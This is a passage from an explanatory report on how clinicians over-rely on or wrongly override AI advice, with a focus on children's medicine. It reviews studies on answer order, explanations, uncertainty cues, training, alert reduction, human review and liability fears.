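The clearest test of effects on both over-reliance and wrong overrides involved trainee teachers, not clinicians. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), students at a Chinese university read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise their answers. Another group saw the recommendation first. Six of the 12 recommendations contained a deliberate error.

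When the recommendation was misleading, people who answered before seeing it had 1.91 times the odds of a correct answer compared with those who saw it first (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). When it was sound, they had 0.82 times the odds (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). That decrease could be due to chance, but Yan cautions that the experiment did not show the two orders to be equivalent.

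Even a small loss of accuracy when the advice is sound could matter. Suppose students who saw the recommendation first were right 50% of the time when it was misleading and 80% of the time when it was sound. Under Yan's odds ratios, answering before seeing it would change those figures to about 66% and 77%. Answering first would then improve overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the recommendations were misleading.

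In a trial with doctors, however, seeing the AI's analysis first may have worked better than answering first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it, compared with 75% without AI. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%).

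The two results are compatible. Half of the AI recommendations in Yan's study were wrong, while the AI in the physicians' trial averaged 87% on its own, so the physicians had less to gain from resisting it.

When the doctor answers first, that answer can also bias the AI's second opinion if the AI receives it. Everett and colleagues examined 58 of their cases. The AI's list of diagnoses, which was supposed to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. The AI should therefore produce its own analysis before it receives the doctor's.

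Delaying the advice is a looser version of the same remedy, because it gives doctors time to form a view without making them record it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis but suggestions made after doctors had formed a hypothesis did little. Late recommendations also had little effect, good or bad, in the paediatric trauma experiment, but it did not test early ones.

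Paediatric researchers have not compared showing clinicians the AI's output before they make their own assessment with showing it afterwards, though they have used both orders. The Leipzig doctors looked for fractures before seeing the AI's marks, while radiologists in the American bone-age trial saw the AI's number first.

### Do explanations help people spot bad advice?

An experiment published in JAMA in December 2023 found little sign that explaining how an AI reached its answer helps clinicians spot its mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that in the experiment, Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan showed 572 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The last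 is a disease of adults, so the results are not paediatric evidence.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with an explanation | 77.4% |
| Systematically biased AI | 61.7% |
| Systematically biased AI with an explanation | 63.9% |

Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw the biased predictions. Adding image-based explanations reduced that loss by only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that an AI could be systematically biased for some groups of patients.

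Later work suggests that the form of the explanation matters. Spitzer and colleagues gave 20 published cases with CT or MRI images to 101 American radiologists, only five of whom listed paediatric radiology as a specialty. Some worked without AI, and the rest received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The table gives ranges because results varied with whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

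| Format | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (could be chance) |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (could be chance) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 helps doctors notice its errors. Radiologists followed wrong advice less often with this format than with a list of five diagnoses, but about as often as with a single diagnosis and no explanation. Some of the format's advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong, the step-by-step format had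 no significant advantage, though a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness did favour it. The step-by-step advice was wrong in only four cases, which is a small basis for any conclusion about catching errors.

The result for the list is more surprising, since listing several possibilities seems an honest way to express doubt. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop looking for others. This could be a particular problem when a child has a rare disease that isn't on the list.

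Citations have a similar weakness. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians working in dermatology judged whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. When most of the physicians rating a question thought at least one source did, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But when physicians thought a source supported a wrong answer from the model, they gave up most of their own right answers. This doesn't prove that the citations caused them to switch, because a doctor already inclined to accept an answer may judge its sources more generously.

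Physicians also tend to favor an AI's answer when they like its explanation. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians preferred one model's visible reasoning in 265 cases and ranked its answer first in 57.7% of them. In the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning, they ranked its answer first only once. They still trusted some wrong answers and distrusted some right ones, so a persuasive explanation did not reliably indicate a correct answer.

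### Showing how sure the AI is

Ideally, displaying the AI's uncertainty would make doctors check doubtful advice more carefully and accept reliable advice more readily, reducing both over-reliance and wrong overrides. This works only if the AI's confidence is lower when its advice is wrong.

Qazi and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a randomised trial of behavioural nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented. They posted the results in June 2026 as a preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

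A general cue showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. A second cue, specific to each case, showed a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the AI recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

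This is encouraging, but the abstract does not report separate results for cases with sound advice and cases with errors. The hypothetical warning label at the start of this section would have raised accuracy by 7.5 points in a trial where half the advice was wrong, even though it made doctors reject some good advice. The nudge may have improved decisions on the flawed cases without leading anyone to reject good advice. But if it worked like the label, it could do harm when used with a more accurate tool.

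The traffic light may also work less well on errors that arise naturally. It can warn a doctor only if the other models detect the error, and they may detect an error that researchers inserted into a recommendation more easily than one that all the models share. If all of them labeled a baby's rare metabolic disease as a stomach bug, the doctor would see a green light beside the wrong diagnosis.

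*You can't nudge your way out of a clinical judgment problem*, a commentary from the consultancy Nordic, also warns that nudges tend to have smaller effects outside academic studies. One of the trial's researchers works at the Children's Hospital in Lahore, but the abstract doesn't give the ages of the patients in the cases.

#### The wrist X-ray study

A registered British study should show whether more information about an AI's reliability helps clinicians looking for fractures. In the University of Oxford's *Evaluating how artificial intelligence affects clinicians’ decisions when interpreting wrist X-rays* (2026), 28 clinicians first diagnosed each case alone and then saw the AI's output. For some cases they saw only a suggested diagnosis, and for others a short report that added the AI's confidence, comments on image quality and a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the X-ray).

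The study finished in February 2026, and its record, last edited in March, contains no results. All the X-rays came from patients aged 18 or over, so the study will not show how clinicians use such a display when reading X-rays of children's growing bones.

The planned analysis is useful because it covers agreement with the AI both when it is right and when it is wrong. The comparison between displays will be harder to interpret. Every clinician saw a given case in the same format, so if the cases shown in the high-information display happened to be easier, its longer report would look better than it is. The record also originally described a heatmap in both displays, but an edit in March, after the study had finished, removed it from the low-information one. The edit may only correct the description, but it affects what the study compares.

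Some paediatric software already displays uncertainty, such as the fracture program in Leipzig, which uses question marks. The researchers didn't test a version without them, so we don't know whether the question marks improved the doctors' decisions.

### Training

Training is the remedy hospitals can adopt most easily, but there is little evidence that it prevents over-reliance. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* scored much lower when given erroneous advice, despite a 20-hour course on AI. Both groups in the nudge trial had also had AI training, yet the group without the cues did worse. Neither trial had an untrained group, so the courses may have helped somewhat.

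*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that language models bring larger benefits when doctors also receive AI training. That finding is about overall benefit, not doctors' ability to resist wrong advice.

What the course teaches probably matters. A general lesson that AI makes mistakes gives doctors a reason to doubt good and bad advice equally. A lesson on one tool's known weak spots, such as feet and elbows for the Leipzig software, might reduce both over-reliance and wrong overrides. A children's hospital could easily test this by training half its junior doctors and comparing how often each group follows right and wrong advice.

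### Removing low-value alerts

Most remedies try to make people more careful with advice. Removing useless alerts should instead make them more willing to act on the alerts that remain, because a larger share of those will be right. But the hospital risks removing some useful alerts too.

Dosing-alert software at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio flagged 1,935 orders, of which 155 contained a dosing error. Suppose the hospital removed half of the 1,780 false alarms but also lost 15 real warnings. The share of flagged orders with an error would rise from 8% to nearly 14%. If prescribers had heeded 20% of the real warnings before the change, they would have corrected 31 errors. To correct as many afterwards, they would need to heed about 22% of the remaining 140, so a slight improvement in attention would make up for the lost warnings.

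However, the study of Seattle's alert reductions didn't measure whether prescribers responded better to the remaining alerts, so we can't assume that attention would improve. A proper test would need pharmacists to review a sample of orders from before and after the change, including orders that no longer set off an alert.

Hospitals can also hide an alert from only the staff who don't need it. Nordic's commentator, a former chief medical information officer, points out that a warning about two drugs may help a new doctor but be useless to a cardiologist who prescribes them together every week. By the same reasoning, a children's hospital could hide warnings about routine high doses from its cancer specialists. But a specialist who mistyped one of those doses would then get no warning, unless the software still flagged doses above a higher limit.

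### Is a human check enough?

As a simpler safeguard, many hospitals and regulators leave the final decision to a clinician. A good argument for this is that clinicians can examine the child, talk to the parents and notice facts the software never received. If the software misses 5% of fractures, a doctor working alone would miss 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.5% of fractures would get past both.

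Some evidence supports this confidence. Clinicians in the paediatric trauma experiment rarely abandoned a right answer after receiving wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference in notes between doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient and doctors who didn't. This suggests that doctors weren't copying the assessments wholesale, but it is weaker evidence that they caught the chatbot's errors, because a few harmful cases of over-reliance would hardly change the notes as a whole.

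The argument fails because the doctor's mistakes are no longer unrelated to the software's once she has seen its answer. If a false all-clear raised her chance of missing the fracture from 10% to 40%, they would both miss 2% of fractures, four times as many as in the simple calculation. Jabbour's team found an effect of this kind. Clinicians were less accurate with a biased AI than with none, and the team concluded that clinicians may not be a reliable "failsafe". According to AuntMinnieEurope, an accompanying editorial warned that time pressure would probably make such errors worse.

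Over-reliance also occurs in real care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-tracing readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm seen mainly in adults. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

A human check doesn't always improve a decision, because it can also introduce errors by overruling correct advice. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who had its advice. The radiologists worked from written cases and had no patient to examine, which put them at a disadvantage.

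A second check works best if the second person hasn't already accepted the advice. The next-day radiology review in Leipzig and the pharmacist's approval in Shanghai can catch wrong overrides as well as over-reliance, though they need staff that a small hospital may not have.

### The fear of blame

Doctors may also follow or reject advice to protect themselves. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one invented case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

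| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

If radiologists expect these judgements, they have a strong reason to follow an AI that flags a problem, but much less reason to question one that finds nothing. Fear of blame could prevent some wrong overrides while encouraging unnecessary tests and omission errors. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists avoid disagreeing with AI "because the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that the extra tests then burden patients. For a small child, those tests might involve radiation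 from a CT scan or sedation for an MRI.

The same group found that having doctors give their answer before seeing the AI's may offer some legal protection. In a second experiment, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who overrode an AI's correct warning. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's warning already visible, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the warning. The diagnosis was equally wrong in both versions, so the jurors were responding to the procedure. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026) that reading every scan twice takes longer.

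Treatment advice raises the opposite fear, that a court will blame a doctor for following an AI's unusual suggestion. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this by asking American adults to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was in an invented case of a woman harmed by chemotherapy. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, the doctor was rated 5.77 for accepting the advice and 3.87 for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, the ratings were 5.09 for accepting and 4.55 for rejecting, so overriding the AI to give standard care did not protect the doctor.

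Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment, mostly in 2023. They added German adults and German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. As in the first experiment, participants thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it, and this held in all three groups. They judged accepting and rejecting non-standard advice about equally reasonable, although the equivalence test would have counted a moderate difference as equivalent. Among Americans, rejecting standard advice lowered the rating by 0.71 points, compared with 1.90 in the first experiment. People may have become more aware that AI makes mistakes, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

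These experiments measured how people judge doctors, not how doctors act, and every patient whose age or illness they described was an adult. Jurors might be harsher when the patient is a child. Clinicians in the paediatric trauma experiment worried that a lawyer might use an ignored recommendation against them, even if nobody has measured how that worry affects their decisions.

Hospitals could reduce the pressure by publishing how often a tool is wrong, since jurors in the first experiment were more lenient once they knew this. A children's hospital using a tool tested only on adults would have no error rate for children to give jurors.
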